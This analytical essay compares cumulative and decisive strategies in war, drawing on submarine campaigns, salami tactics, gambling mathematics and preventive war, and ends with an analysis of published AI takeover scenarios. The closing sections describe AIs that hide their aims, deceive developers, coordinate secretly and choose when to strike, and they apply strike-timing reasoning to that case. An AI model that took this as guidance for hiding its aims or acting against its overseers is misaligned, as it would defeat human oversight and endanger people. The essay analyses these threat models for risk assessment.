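The torpedo's faults concealed one another. NavWeaps dates the official admission of the depth problem to August 1942. On 24 June 1943 the navy ordered the magnetic exploders switched off, which stopped the premature explosions but exposed the weakness of the contact exploder, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*. In July the submarine Tinosa fired eleven duds under nearly perfect conditions. The historian Clay Blair, quoted in Zimmerman (2013), estimated that the navy took 21 months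 of war to isolate all three defects. For much of that time the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the captains' aim.

At first, many American submarine captains were too cautious, and codebreakers could tell them little about where merchant ships were. Even so, from the start the submarines sank ships faster than Japan built them. By October 1942 they had sunk 480,000 tons, while Japan had built 212,000, according to Pearsall (1994), *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns*. With better torpedoes, bolder captains and broken Japanese codes, the submarines doubled their sinkings in 1943 without making more patrols.

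When a torpedo was a dud, the American crew usually lost one chance at one ship, and crews had years to find the fault. Japan also made poor use of the delay. Its planners expected to lose 800,000 tons of shipping in the first year and less after that, but it lost nearly a million tons in the first year, and the rate then rose.

Japan did eventually organise convoys, but it had few escorts and they were poorly equipped. American codebreakers also read the daily positions that convoys reported, which removed much of the benefit of sailing in groups. Japan also badly overcounted the submarines it sank. After the war it listed 468 American submarines as certainly sunk, when the United States had lost 48 on combat operations. The US Navy had encouraged the mistake by saying nothing about its submarines, and Japan had little reason to change its methods while it thought it was winning.

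### How much of Japan's defeat the submarines explain

Japanese shipyards replaced 27% of losses from all causes in the first period Pearsall covers, and never more than 45% in the later ones. Over the whole war, Japan lost about 8.3 million tons by this count and built 3.2 million. Without the 4.9 million tons that submarines sank, its losses would have been about 3.4 million, and construction would nearly have kept pace. This comparison is rough because, as Pearsall points out, Japan built as much as it did partly because submarines were sinking so much, and American aircraft would have found more targets if submarines had left more ships afloat.

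The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) reports that Japan's imports of 16 major commodities fell from 20 million metric tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. It calls the war on shipping "perhaps the most decisive single factor" in the collapse of Japan's economy and military supply, but adds that there were never enough submarines to enforce a blockade. Carrier aircraft also sank 186,000 tons of shipping in two days at the base of Truk in February 1944, and bombers dropped mines that closed ports and repair yards in 1945. Submarines had no specific orders to hunt oil tankers until 1944, and according to the Survey, an earlier start might have brought on the fuel crisis a year sooner.

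Anyone counting Japan's weapons could easily have missed the damage. O'Brien's *The air and sea war against Japan, 1942–4* (2015) reports that the Japanese navy still had almost 3,900 aircraft ready for operations in April 1944. But the fuel shortage had cut pilots' training, including in navigation. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024) recounts that at the worst times up to half the aircraft flying to distant bases never arrived.

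In *How the War Was Won*, the historian Phillips O'Brien builds a general theory on losses of this kind. He argues that the Second World War had no decisive battles, and that Germany and Japan lost because Allied air and sea power stopped them from producing weapons, moving them to the front and using them there. Harrison's (2015) review, *World War II*, supports part of this argument with spending figures. Aircraft, warships and their armament made up 83% of Japan's munitions output in 1944, so attacks on fuel and transport hit most of the munitions Japan was making.

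Harrison nevertheless thinks O'Brien may go too far. Ships and aircraft need territory to operate from, and Japan's land war in China also mattered. If each country divided its spending so that an extra dollar bought the same fighting power in every arm, no single arm or theatre decided the war. Murray (2017), in a review also titled *How the War Was Won*, finds the link between cause and effect hard to see in Europe but clearer for Japan.

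O'Brien, too, credits more than the submarines. In *American Strategy in the Pacific after Midway* he calls the advance to the Mariana Islands the vital step in winning the Pacific war, because bombers based there could reach Japan. That advance was sequential, and it made the later bombing and mining possible. O'Brien considers General MacArthur's parallel advance to the Philippines unnecessary. Eno partly disagrees because the landings at Leyte drew out the Japanese fleet and led to its destruction, but he thinks American forces should have stopped there.

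Submarines therefore account for much of Japan's inability to supply its industry and fuel its forces, but they explain its surrender less well. The Survey judged that Japan was virtually isolated by the spring of 1945, yet its government fought on until August, when it faced two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack within days of each other.

### Germany's calculation in 1917

In December 1916, the chief of Germany's naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, tried to work out the threshold in advance. He estimated in a memorandum that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including 3 million tons from neutral countries. If U-boats sank merchant ships without warning, he expected them to destroy 600,000 tons a month and to frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships. Over five months, that came to 3 million tons sunk and 1.2 million deterred, or 39% of the total. He thought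 Britain could not bear this loss and would make peace by August, before American troops could affect the war.

The campaign began on 1 February 1917. U-boats sank about 520,000 tons that month, 560,000 in March and 860,000 in April. Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, warned that Germany would win unless the losses stopped soon. From February to June the U-boats averaged about 650,000 tons a month, which met Holtzendorff's target for the full five months, but Britain did not ask for peace.

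Holtzendorff got the threshold wrong because he assumed that Britain would go on using its ships as before. The government instead gave scarce cargo space to essentials and ploughed up grassland to grow food, so a 39% loss of ships did not have to mean a 39% loss of what Britain most needed. It also pressed neutral owners to keep sailing, and many did. The United States, which the campaign had helped bring into the war in April, sent destroyers and supplied more shipping.

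Convoys then cut the rate of sinking. The Admiralty had resisted them, partly because official statistics showed about 2,500 ships arriving in British ports every week, far too many to escort. Most were small coastal vessels, and only about 140 were ocean-going. Once officers corrected the count, convoys looked feasible, and the navy introduced them widely from the summer.

A convoy of thirty ships is not much easier to spot in an ocean than one ship, so the U-boats found long stretches of sea empty. When they met a convoy, they could usually attack only a few ships before the escorts forced them to dive. U-boats sank fewer than 1% of the ships that crossed the ocean in convoy. Total sinkings fell to about 350,000 tons in September, and during 1918 new construction overtook losses.

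### The Atlantic in 1942 and 1943

Germany made a similar calculation a generation later. Early in 1942 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of its navy, estimated that the Allies would build 7 million tons of shipping that year, so sinking 600,000 tons a month would roughly cancel it out. By Pearsall's figures, losses that year exceeded that target. Merchant losses from all causes reached 8.2 million tons, or nearly 690,000 a month, while 5.3 million tons of new ships entered service.

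In 1943 Allied shipyards increased their output to 12.4 million tons of merchant ships, so Germany would have had to sink more than a million tons a month just to stop the fleet from growing. Losses fell to 3.6 million tons that year. American yards had standardised a simple cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, and cut its average building time from about 250 days to 42. Hitler had dismissed reports of the shipbuilding expansion as propaganda.

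Allied defences improved at the same time. Long-range aircraft began to cover the middle of the Atlantic, escorts carried better radar, and codebreakers helped steer convoys away from waiting U-boats. The U-boats had to use radio to gather for group attacks, and their messages revealed where they were. In May 1943 Germany lost about 40 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had replaced Raeder, withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes.

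Germany's best chance had probably come earlier. In the first half of 1941 Britain was losing ships three times as fast as its yards could replace them, but Germany had few U-boats and soon sent many of them to the Mediterranean. By the time Germany had a large fleet, the Allies had better defences and far more shipyards. A cumulative campaign that starts weakly gives the opponent time to learn, and the Americans avoided this problem mainly because Japan learned so little.

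### Gains too small to fight over

An attacker can try to keep each gain too small to provoke a response, whereas a blockade must outpace the response. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose ideas on force Milevski borrowed, called this "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), after taking a sausage one slice at a time. His example is a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little further. No single step seems worth a scolding, and before long he is swimming.

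Suppose each slice of territory is worth 1 to the defender, who would lose 20 by going to war. A defender who looks at one slice at a time never fights, and after thirty slices has lost 30. But a defender who believes from the start that thirty slices are at stake has good reason to resist the first. The tactic therefore depends on the defender's uncertainty about how much the other side means to take, and each new slice reduces that uncertainty. Schelling's remedy was to draw lines where any crossing would be obvious, and to make the response hard to avoid once someone had crossed.

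In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918, against 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded another state to hand territory over. These counts show how states usually gain land, but reveal little about how often each method works when tried. His 2020 study of conquest since 1945 found that attempts to take whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take small areas had not. States increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure was less likely to start a war, though it still could.

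Individual cases turned out very differently. China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, in the mid-1990s without a war and has kept it. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, apparently expecting Britain to protest and then give way, but lost them by mid-June in the war that followed. Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions near Kargil in 1999, and India took most of them back within about three months. Argentina and Pakistan had both taken ground that their opponents were willing and able to recover.

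Richard Maass, another political scientist, studies repeated seizures of this kind in *Salami Tactics*, whose subtitle places them "in the shadow of major war". The phrase reflects the main condition for success, an opponent that could fight but would much rather not. The target must also be divisible into pieces that each matter little, and the taker must be able to stop after each one. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 met the first condition well, since Ukraine's army was weak and its government had just changed. Russia kept Crimea, but Ukraine rebuilt its army with Western help, and Russia met much stronger resistance when it tried to take far more in 2022.

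### Small gains in cyberspace

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states can accumulate strategic gains through computer networks. States are in constant contact in cyberspace, and they mostly exploit each other's weaknesses directly rather than trying to deter or coerce each other. For example, one state may copy another's industrial designs or steal money to evade sanctions. Each operation stays well below the level of an armed attack, but together they may shift the balance of power. A defender who waits for a single operation serious enough to justify retaliation will therefore respond too late.

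Lennart Maschmeyer is more sceptical about what such operations can do. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he treats hacking as a form of subversion, which works by secretly turning an opponent's own systems against them. The attacker wants speed, intensity and control, but improving one usually weakens at least one of the others. Fast operations leave less time to study the target. Intense ones are more likely to reveal the attacker or spread beyond the target.

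Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after long preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, which the White House estimated at about $10 billion, but it spread around the world and hit companies in Russia too.

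These results count most against plans for a decisive cyber strike, which would need speed, intensity and control together. Gains from theft and espionage can accumulate even when the operations are slow and quiet, so the two theories conflict less than they seem to. But Maschmeyer's trade-off also limits how fast small operations can add up, and defenders can close a weakness once they find it. Persistence theory is better at explaining why states keep trying than at showing how much they have gained. Nobody has a common unit for stolen designs, lost access and repaired networks, as there is for ships sunk and ships built.

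### Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries

Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian oil refineries, which intensified in August 2025, is easier to measure. Reuters calculated that month that strikes on ten plants had halted at least 17% of Russia's refining capacity, or about 1.1 million barrels a day. Petrol ran short in several regions, and Russia restricted exports. In October the International Energy Agency estimated that the attacks had cut Russia's crude oil refining by about 500,000 barrels a day.

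The gap between those two figures exists largely because refineries that had been running below capacity processed more oil, and engineers brought damaged units back into service. Reuters reported in November that Russian refining was down only about 3% over the year, despite the heaviest attacks of the war. Ukraine responded by hitting some plants repeatedly.

Losing refining capacity also leaves a country with more alternatives than losing merchant shipping. An island without ships can't import oil at all, while Russia could still export the crude it couldn't refine and buy some petrol from Belarus. The strikes raised Russia's costs and tied up air defences, but by late 2025 they had not stopped its army from getting fuel.

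## Choosing between accumulating and striking

Someone who would probably lose a long contest has a better chance in a short one, and someone with a lasting advantage should avoid staking everything on one action. The mathematics of gambling gives exact versions of both claims, but its assumptions often fail in real conflicts.

### Bold and timid play

Dubins, Savage and Sudderth's *How to Gamble If You Must* begins with a gambler who has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning. Any smaller sum is useless to him, and every bet favours the casino. No combination of unfair bets can add up to a fair one, so his chance of success is below 10%. He does best by playing boldly, which means always staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If he wins even-money bets 49% of the time, bold play gets him the $10,000 about 9.3% of the time. Staking $100 each time succeeds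 0.9% of the time, and staking $1 almost never does.

Now suppose that a gambler with 100 units wants 200, and stakes the same amount each time until he has either 200 or nothing.

| Stake | Average number of bets | Success at 49% per bet | Success at 51% per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,820 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 99 | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 16 | 46% | 54% |
| 100 | 1 | 49% | 51% |

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, derives the formula behind these figures. If each bet succeeds with probability p, and q is 1 − p, unit stakes turn x units into a units with probability

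((q/p)^x − 1) ÷ ((q/p)^a − 1)

Repeated betting favours whoever has the edge because the effect of an edge grows faster than the effect of luck. At 49%, a unit bet loses 0.02 units on average. Over 100 bets the average loss is 2 units, but luck typically moves the result by about 10, so the gambler may easily be ahead. Over 10,000 bets the average loss is 200 units, and luck typically moves the result by only 100. A gambler should therefore make as few bets as possible at bad odds and as many as possible at good odds. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) reports that Sheldon Ross proved unit stakes are best at favourable odds when one unit is the smallest bet allowed. If the casino allows half-unit bets, the 98.2% rises to 99.97%.

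By this reasoning, a single stroke suits the weaker party and accumulation suits the stronger. Naval writers often say nearly the opposite. Wylie observed that a weaker navy tends to resort to attrition or to attacks on the stronger side's trade, as Germany did in both world wars. Holmes takes Wylie to mean that people choose cumulative strategies when they are too weak for sequential ones, or when they want to wear an opponent down away from the main fighting.

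The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "weaker" can mean having fewer resources or having worse odds in each encounter. A gambler with 10 units who wants 200 is very weak in the first sense. If he wins 51% of his bets, betting one unit at a time gives him a 33% chance of reaching 200, while bold play gives him about 5%. Guerrillas who can choose when to fight may be in the same position. Germany's submarines had favourable odds in early 1917 but lost them once Britain adopted convoys, and from then on a longer campaign favoured Britain.

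### Odds, targets and opponents that change

Bold play is the best choice only for someone who values nothing short of the target. The gambler in the casino has to play because the money he already has is useless to him, but few governments or armies are in that position. A weak state that can accept its present borders would usually do better not to bet, since even the best strategy at 49% loses more often than it wins.

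The odds may also change as a party grows. Schweinsberg reports that Dubins showed bold play may then no longer be the best strategy. Suppose a gambler with 100 units wants 300 and wins 49% of his bets, except that he wins only 10% when he has exactly 200. Under bold play, he must win a bet at 200 to reach his goal, so he succeeds less than 9% of the time. If he stakes 50 first, and then everything once he has 150, he succeeds at least 24% of the time. A conspiracy or a rising state can face a similar problem when it is big enough to alarm its opponents but too small to beat them.

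*On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* considers a gambler whose target rises because his debt to a loan shark grows with every bet. In some casinos, bold play is then no longer the best strategy, even though a growing debt might seem to favour it more. Schweinsberg reports that bold play remains best for even-money bets.

An opponent can also limit how much one action decides. For a gambler with a 49% chance of winning each bet, the best possible chance of turning 100 units into 200 falls from 49% to 40% if the casino caps stakes at 10 units, and to 1.8% if it caps them at one unit. Governments that fear coups do something similar when they divide the troops around the capital among rival commanders, so that capturing one headquarters does little to decide the outcome.

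The largest change comes from an opponent who also chooses stakes. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) replaces the casino with a second player who wants all the money, and the two choose their stakes simultaneously. If the odds are fixed and each player risks only their own stake, both do best by betting one unit at a time. Because the other player doesn't have to match a large stake, raising it only increases what its owner can lose. With 100 units each, the player who wins 49% of rounds is back to a 1.8% chance of winning all the money.

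Pontiggia also studies games in which a larger stake improves the odds of winning the round. In these games, the weaker player should stake everything and the stronger player should stake one unit. How well this works for the weaker player depends on how much a large stake helps. Suppose again that each player has 100 units and the weaker one would win 49% of rounds at equal stakes. The weaker player must then win 100 rounds in a row. In one version of the game, staking 100 against 1 wins the round about 99% of the time, and the weaker player's overall chance is still about 49%. In another, no stake can raise the chance of winning a round above 98%, and the overall chance falls below 7%.

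A single stroke therefore suits a weaker party only if it can make the opponent risk everything at once. A coup can do this because a government cannot withdraw from its capital and commit its forces gradually. Japan could not do this to the United States in 1941 because it could not reach the shipyards that would replace the American fleet.

### When waiting pays

A party that intends to strike can often improve its chances by preparing for longer, but every extra year gives others more time to stop it. Let p(t) be the chance that a strike succeeds if it comes after t years, and h the yearly risk that something ends the plan first. That risk includes discovery, but also a purge, a leader's death or a rival who moves sooner. The overall chance of success is

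p(t) × exp(−ht)

This increases with time as long as p′/p is greater than h, where p′ is the amount p gains per year. Waiting is therefore better as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success is greater than the yearly risk.

Suppose a strike would succeed 40% of the time today and the chance rises by 4 percentage points a year. The chance's proportional growth rate, p′/p, starts at 4/40, or 10% a year. If h, the rate at which the plan risks ending early, is 5% a year, waiting improves the odds at first. After ten years the chance of success has reached 80%, p′/p has fallen to 5%, and further waiting doesn't help. But the plan has a 39% chance of ending during those ten years, so the overall chance of success is about 49%, only 9 points better than striking at once. If h is 15%, the party should strike immediately, since a year's delay would reduce its overall chance from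 40% to 38%.

The rule covers only the near future, so it can miss a large improvement that comes later. If the chance of success stays at 40% for three years and then jumps to 80%, p′/p is zero today and striking now is best under the rule. But even with h at 15%, waiting for the jump gives an overall chance of 51%, compared with 40% for striking now. An analyst should therefore compare the overall chance at every plausible date. The same comparison matters in judging whether an AI system would wait before acting against people.

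Growth can also raise the risk, because opponents who see a party getting stronger have more reason to stop it. In the first example, if h starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a year, the best time to strike is after a little under three years instead of ten.

### Preventive war and closing windows

When the chance of success is falling (p′ < 0), waiting never helps. Political scientists call this a closing window of opportunity. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta partly to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power.

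War between such states is costly, and the rising side could offer concessions to avoid it. James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may fight anyway because the rising side cannot make a binding promise. Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now but would have a 40% chance in ten years. The two could divide whatever they dispute 60–40 today, but in ten years the rising state could demand a larger share, and nobody could enforce the original deal. If the declining state's expected loss is larger than the cost of fighting, it may prefer war now.

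German and Japanese leaders both reasoned like this. According to the German foreign minister's later account, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. In 1941 an American embargo cut off most of Japan's oil supply. The Japanese navy expected to have about 70% of American naval strength at the end of that year and about 30% by 1944. According to Jones (2025), Wylie thought that the American note of 26 November left Japan to choose between withdrawing from China and going to war.

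A closing window is a reason to fight now rather than later, but it doesn't show that fighting now is better than never fighting. Japan's chances in 1941 were poor and getting worse, and Tojo, soon to be prime minister, compared the decision to jumping off a high temple platform with one's eyes shut. Japan's leaders believed they had to take the risk. They could have given up their conquests in China, which would have been humiliating but far less harmful than what followed. Jones reports that Wylie also thought a state that begins a limited war needs enough strength in reserve to fight an unlimited one. Japan lacked that reserve, so it could not stop the United States from prolonging the war.

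States also let many windows close. Germany did not attack France in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled Russia, France's ally. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a large nuclear arsenal, though some American officials proposed it. Richard Ned Lebow found in 1984 that states often do not act on such windows. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), argues that leaders often see windows that do not exist. A forecast that a declining party will strike should therefore allow for leaders who misjudge the trend, and for leaders who judge it correctly and still decide against war.

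### Pressure first, then the blow

Many successful plans combine accumulation with a final strike. Accumulation of the kind Wylie described makes the later strike more likely to succeed, mainly by removing steps the strike would otherwise depend on. As with the waiting rule, the choice depends on comparing two risks. If a step has a 90% chance of success, removing it in advance is worthwhile as long as the preparation has less than a 10% chance of getting the whole plan stopped. For a step with a 50% chance of success, that limit rises to 50%. Preparation should therefore concentrate on the steps most likely to fail, even when they are the most dangerous to work on.

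The best-known plan of this kind is in Mao's *On Protracted War* (1938), a series of lectures on China's war with Japan. He expected three stages. First, Japan would advance while China gave up territory but kept its army. Japan would then run short of troops, and a long stalemate would follow in which guerrillas wore down its garrisons. Finally, China would counterattack, mainly with large mobile forces and increasingly with assaults on fortified positions. Guerrillas would still help but would no longer do most of the fighting.

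Mao wrote that nobody could predict the details of any stage but that the main trends were visible, much as one can predict what share of pinballs will go left but not the path of any one ball. He wanted to fight only battles he was certain to win, and none that staked the whole nation. He pointed out that a gambler who loses everything on one throw cannot play again. He said a small country could not follow this policy, because the policy depends on having territory to give up.

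The final stage against Japan did not happen as Mao described. In 1944 Japan was still strong enough to launch its largest offensive of the war in China, and it surrendered the next year mainly because of American and Soviet actions. Mao had partly allowed for this, writing that China could not win without foreign support and changes inside Japan. His stages fit the Chinese civil war better. The Communists built up their forces for years, then destroyed the main Nationalist armies in three huge conventional campaigns between September 1948 and January 1949.

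Judging when to begin the final stage is difficult, but a party that has accumulated strength can often survive a mistake. In 1951 the Vietnamese commander Vo Nguyen Giap attacked French positions in the Red River delta too early and lost thousands of men. He returned to smaller operations, and three years later his army captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. That victory depended on a French decision to put the garrison in a remote valley, which Giap could not have planned for, but he had an army ready to exploit a serious French mistake.

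An uprising leaves less room for error. Wylie warned in 1952 against encouraging a revolt in an enemy country before a friendly army was close enough to support it. Modern weapons are too expensive for rebels to make or hide in large numbers, so he thought a revolt needed the support of either its own country's army or a foreign one. Years of quiet organising might recruit the rebels, but the outcome would still depend on whether troops arrived during the few days they were needed.

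Accumulation can also provide several ways to deliver the final blow. By the summer of 1945 the United States could invade Japan, continue the blockade or use atomic bombs, and Eno argues that the submarine campaign had made all three more feasible. He adds that nobody could be sure the bombs would work or make Japan surrender. But unless the United States conquered the whole country, all three options depended on Japan's leaders deciding to surrender, so they were not independent backups.

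That decision was very close. On 9 August, after the first atomic bomb and the Soviet attack, and with news of the second bomb arriving during the meeting, the six members of Japan's supreme war council split three to three over the terms of surrender. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock. On the night of 14 August, army officers occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of his surrender announcement to stop its broadcast, but they did not find it. Three and a half years of accumulated pressure had left Japan unable to win, but the date of its surrender still depended on the emperor breaking a tie and the officers failing to find the recording.

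## AI scenarios that depend on a decisive move

In most published stories of AI takeover, a system gathers strength for months or years and then acts once. The final act usually looks easy because the preparation has given the system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete domination if it tries. The plausibility of such a story therefore depends more on whether the system could prepare without people stopping it than on the final act.

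### The main scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the pattern for these scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI takes over that work and becomes far more capable. In the third, it prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and in the fourth it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset. Bostrom names six skills that would matter, including strategy, hacking and technological research. An AI would not need all six at the start, since one that was very good at AI research might use that skill to develop the others. But he counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The open phase would therefore be easy,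 almost by definition, for an AI that had already acquired several such skills.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a scenario much closer to a pure single stroke, in which an AI secretly designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently capable AI could do, so he expects the real method to be better. However many machines there were, they would all share one design, and a flaw in it could disable them all, much as one faulty torpedo design held back the whole American submarine fleet.

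Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a slower story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control. Its copies spend months gathering money, computing power and influence, and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it for treatment, and robots gradually replace the workers who die. Three years after its creation, it finds out how to make itself far more intelligent without changing its goals, after which nobody can resist it. The pandemic is a decisive blow that comes in the middle of the plan. Sable still needs human workers for some time afterwards and would be in danger if they discovered the cause.

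The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario has two endings, which split after researchers find evidence that an advanced AI is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the developer keeps using the AI for fear of losing to China. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and both governments hand the AIs more and more authority, factories and robots. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers return to a design they can monitor, and humans stay in control, though a small group holds most of the power.

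When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author's central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was already 2028, and by that November it had moved to about 2030. A later date does not change how the steps depend on one another, but slower progress through the same events would give people more time to notice and respond, making the race ending somewhat less likely as well as later.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes a takeover that doesn't require AI smarter than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. In his scenario, the copies mostly behave well while their numbers and their role in the economy grow, then turn on people together when they see a good chance. He assumes that the AIs want to do this and will cooperate, and asks only whether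 they would win.

| Scenario | What accumulates | What must stay secret | What the final act needs | Which steps have alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligence, then plans and resources | The AI's aims and preparations | Abilities beyond those of all humanity | Which skills come first |
| Yudkowsky | Copies of a hidden weapon | The weapon and its purpose | A new technology that works everywhere the first time | Which technology to use |
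| Yudkowsky and Soares | Money, computers, influence and robots | Sable's escape and its part in the pandemic | Robots to replace workers, then a leap in intelligence | Escape, funding and access to laboratories |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Trust, authority, factories and robots | The AIs' real aims and their deal | An economy that runs without people | Most ways of carrying out the final attack |
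| Karnofsky | Copies, money and human allies | The full scale of the threat | AIs that act together from a base safe from shutdown | How to get the base, and which weapons to use |

All the scenarios except Yudkowsky's 2022 strike consist mainly of accumulation followed by a single stroke. In the early stages, a failed theft or a person who refuses to help may set the AI back only a little, as in a cumulative strategy. But the same system is behind all these acts, so exposing one could expose the rest. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because people openly give the AIs most of what they accumulate. People also discover the AIs' deception, but in the race ending they don't respond effectively.

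### Whether the method matters

In *Resources for Part II*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story of Sable's plan isn't a prediction, and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any one path very unlikely. They argue that the outcome can still be predictable when "many paths lead to the same destination". They compare it to playing the chess program Stockfish, where a human opponent can't predict the program's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

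Their note *Why did you pick this setup?* gives other ways the story could start. In one, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough while people patch its faults, until one ordinary day the world passes the point where coordinated AIs could push humanity aside if they tried. Nobody sees that point coming, which makes it a threshold in Wylie's sense. Another note, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that they chose an especially slow version, and that Sable could have gone almost directly from its first night to superintelligence. In their view, then, the book's accumulation phase is optional.

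This defence is sound if the routes are independent. Suppose an AI has ten routes to takeover, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Proving that one route is impossible only reduces this to 87%.

But if every route requires the AI to stay hidden for a year, and it has a 30% chance of doing so, its overall chance of success cannot exceed 30%, however many routes there are. The AI may also be unable to try them all. If it has to try the ten routes one at a time, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole effort, its chance of success falls from 89% to about 33%. It would do better if it could tell beforehand which route would work, and a superintelligence might well be good at that.

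The scenarios share several steps. The AI must have aims that a takeover would serve. It must hide these aims, or people must fail to act on what they find. It must turn intelligence into physical power and afterwards keep its computers and power stations running. Karnofsky's AIs also need somewhere to operate safe from shutdown, but this step is less likely to fail than it first looks, because he describes several ways to achieve it, including recruiting human allies and striking a deal with a government.

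Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept that the argument depends on the shared steps. They say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intended), and they refer readers to the first part of their book for the arguments on both points. This is a fair answer to critics who attack Sable's particular methods. It also means that the story adds little evidence of its own, because someone who rejects those earlier arguments would reject any similar story for the same reason.

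The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but without any such effect. New weapons also need materials, factories and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its initial design to production at scale, and a shortage of clever engineers was not the only reason.

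*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but it expects less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. Developing the weapons in these scenarios would probably be among the slower fields. Progress in them could still be very fast by historical standards, so this limit weakens Yudkowsky's sudden strike scenario more than it weakens *AI 2027*, where the AIs have years and whole industries to work with.

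The chess engine Stockfish reliably beats people from an equal position, but an average player could beat it if it started with only a king and two pawns. People who disagree about AI takeover often disagree about what resources the AI would start with, and the comparison with Stockfish doesn't settle that.

### One agent, many agents and no agreement

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* divides decisive strategic advantage into four types, according to how many AIs have to act and whether they must cooperate. An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without other AIs' help. A group has a coordination advantage if its members are able to work together and could take over by doing so. A group has a correlation advantage if people would lose control whenever its members all sought power within a certain period, even without working together. Carlsmith counts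 this last kind as two types, one for short periods and one for long periods.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly describe a unilateral advantage. Sable is a borderline case, because it consists of many copies that share a plan. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario and in the last stage of the race ending have a coordination advantage.

Carlsmith thinks that people could prevent any AI from gaining a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it, and that they should try. But they may need other AIs to do this. For example, defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender. As people rely more on AIs to restrain each other, it becomes more likely that those AIs could win if they all changed sides. People could reduce this danger by using tools that are not agents, or by blocking any channel the AIs could use to conspire.

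Cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent correlated action. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many AIs at once. If one AI openly tried to seize power, others might also join because they hoped to share in the victory or feared what would happen to them if it failed. This closely resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join whichever side they expect to win. An AI that acted first would face the same danger as a commander who rebels alone. Copies of one model might predict each other more easily than officers do, but their similarity would also help people, who could learn a lot about the other copies by testing one.

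A long-term correlation advantage is closest to a cumulative strategy. If two AIs seize resources six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second begins. The AIs would therefore have to make gains faster than people could reverse them.

### Who gets only one try

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because an error with a sufficiently dangerous AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Carlsmith connects the phrase to the first moment when an AI has a decisive advantage. Until then, a takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards people are safe only if the AI doesn't choose to attempt one. They may not know when that moment has come, and each more powerful system may bring another.

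Having only one try is not always alarming. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to avoid deadly poison, but poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at very difficult tasks on the first try, as with the Moon landing, because they have learned enough from safer tests that resemble the real thing. The main disagreement is whether tests on weaker AIs resemble the real thing closely enough. Yudkowsky expects some problems, including AIs deceiving their developers, to appear only once an AI is capable enough to cause them. Carlsmith replies that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as when they catch an AI attempting a takeover.

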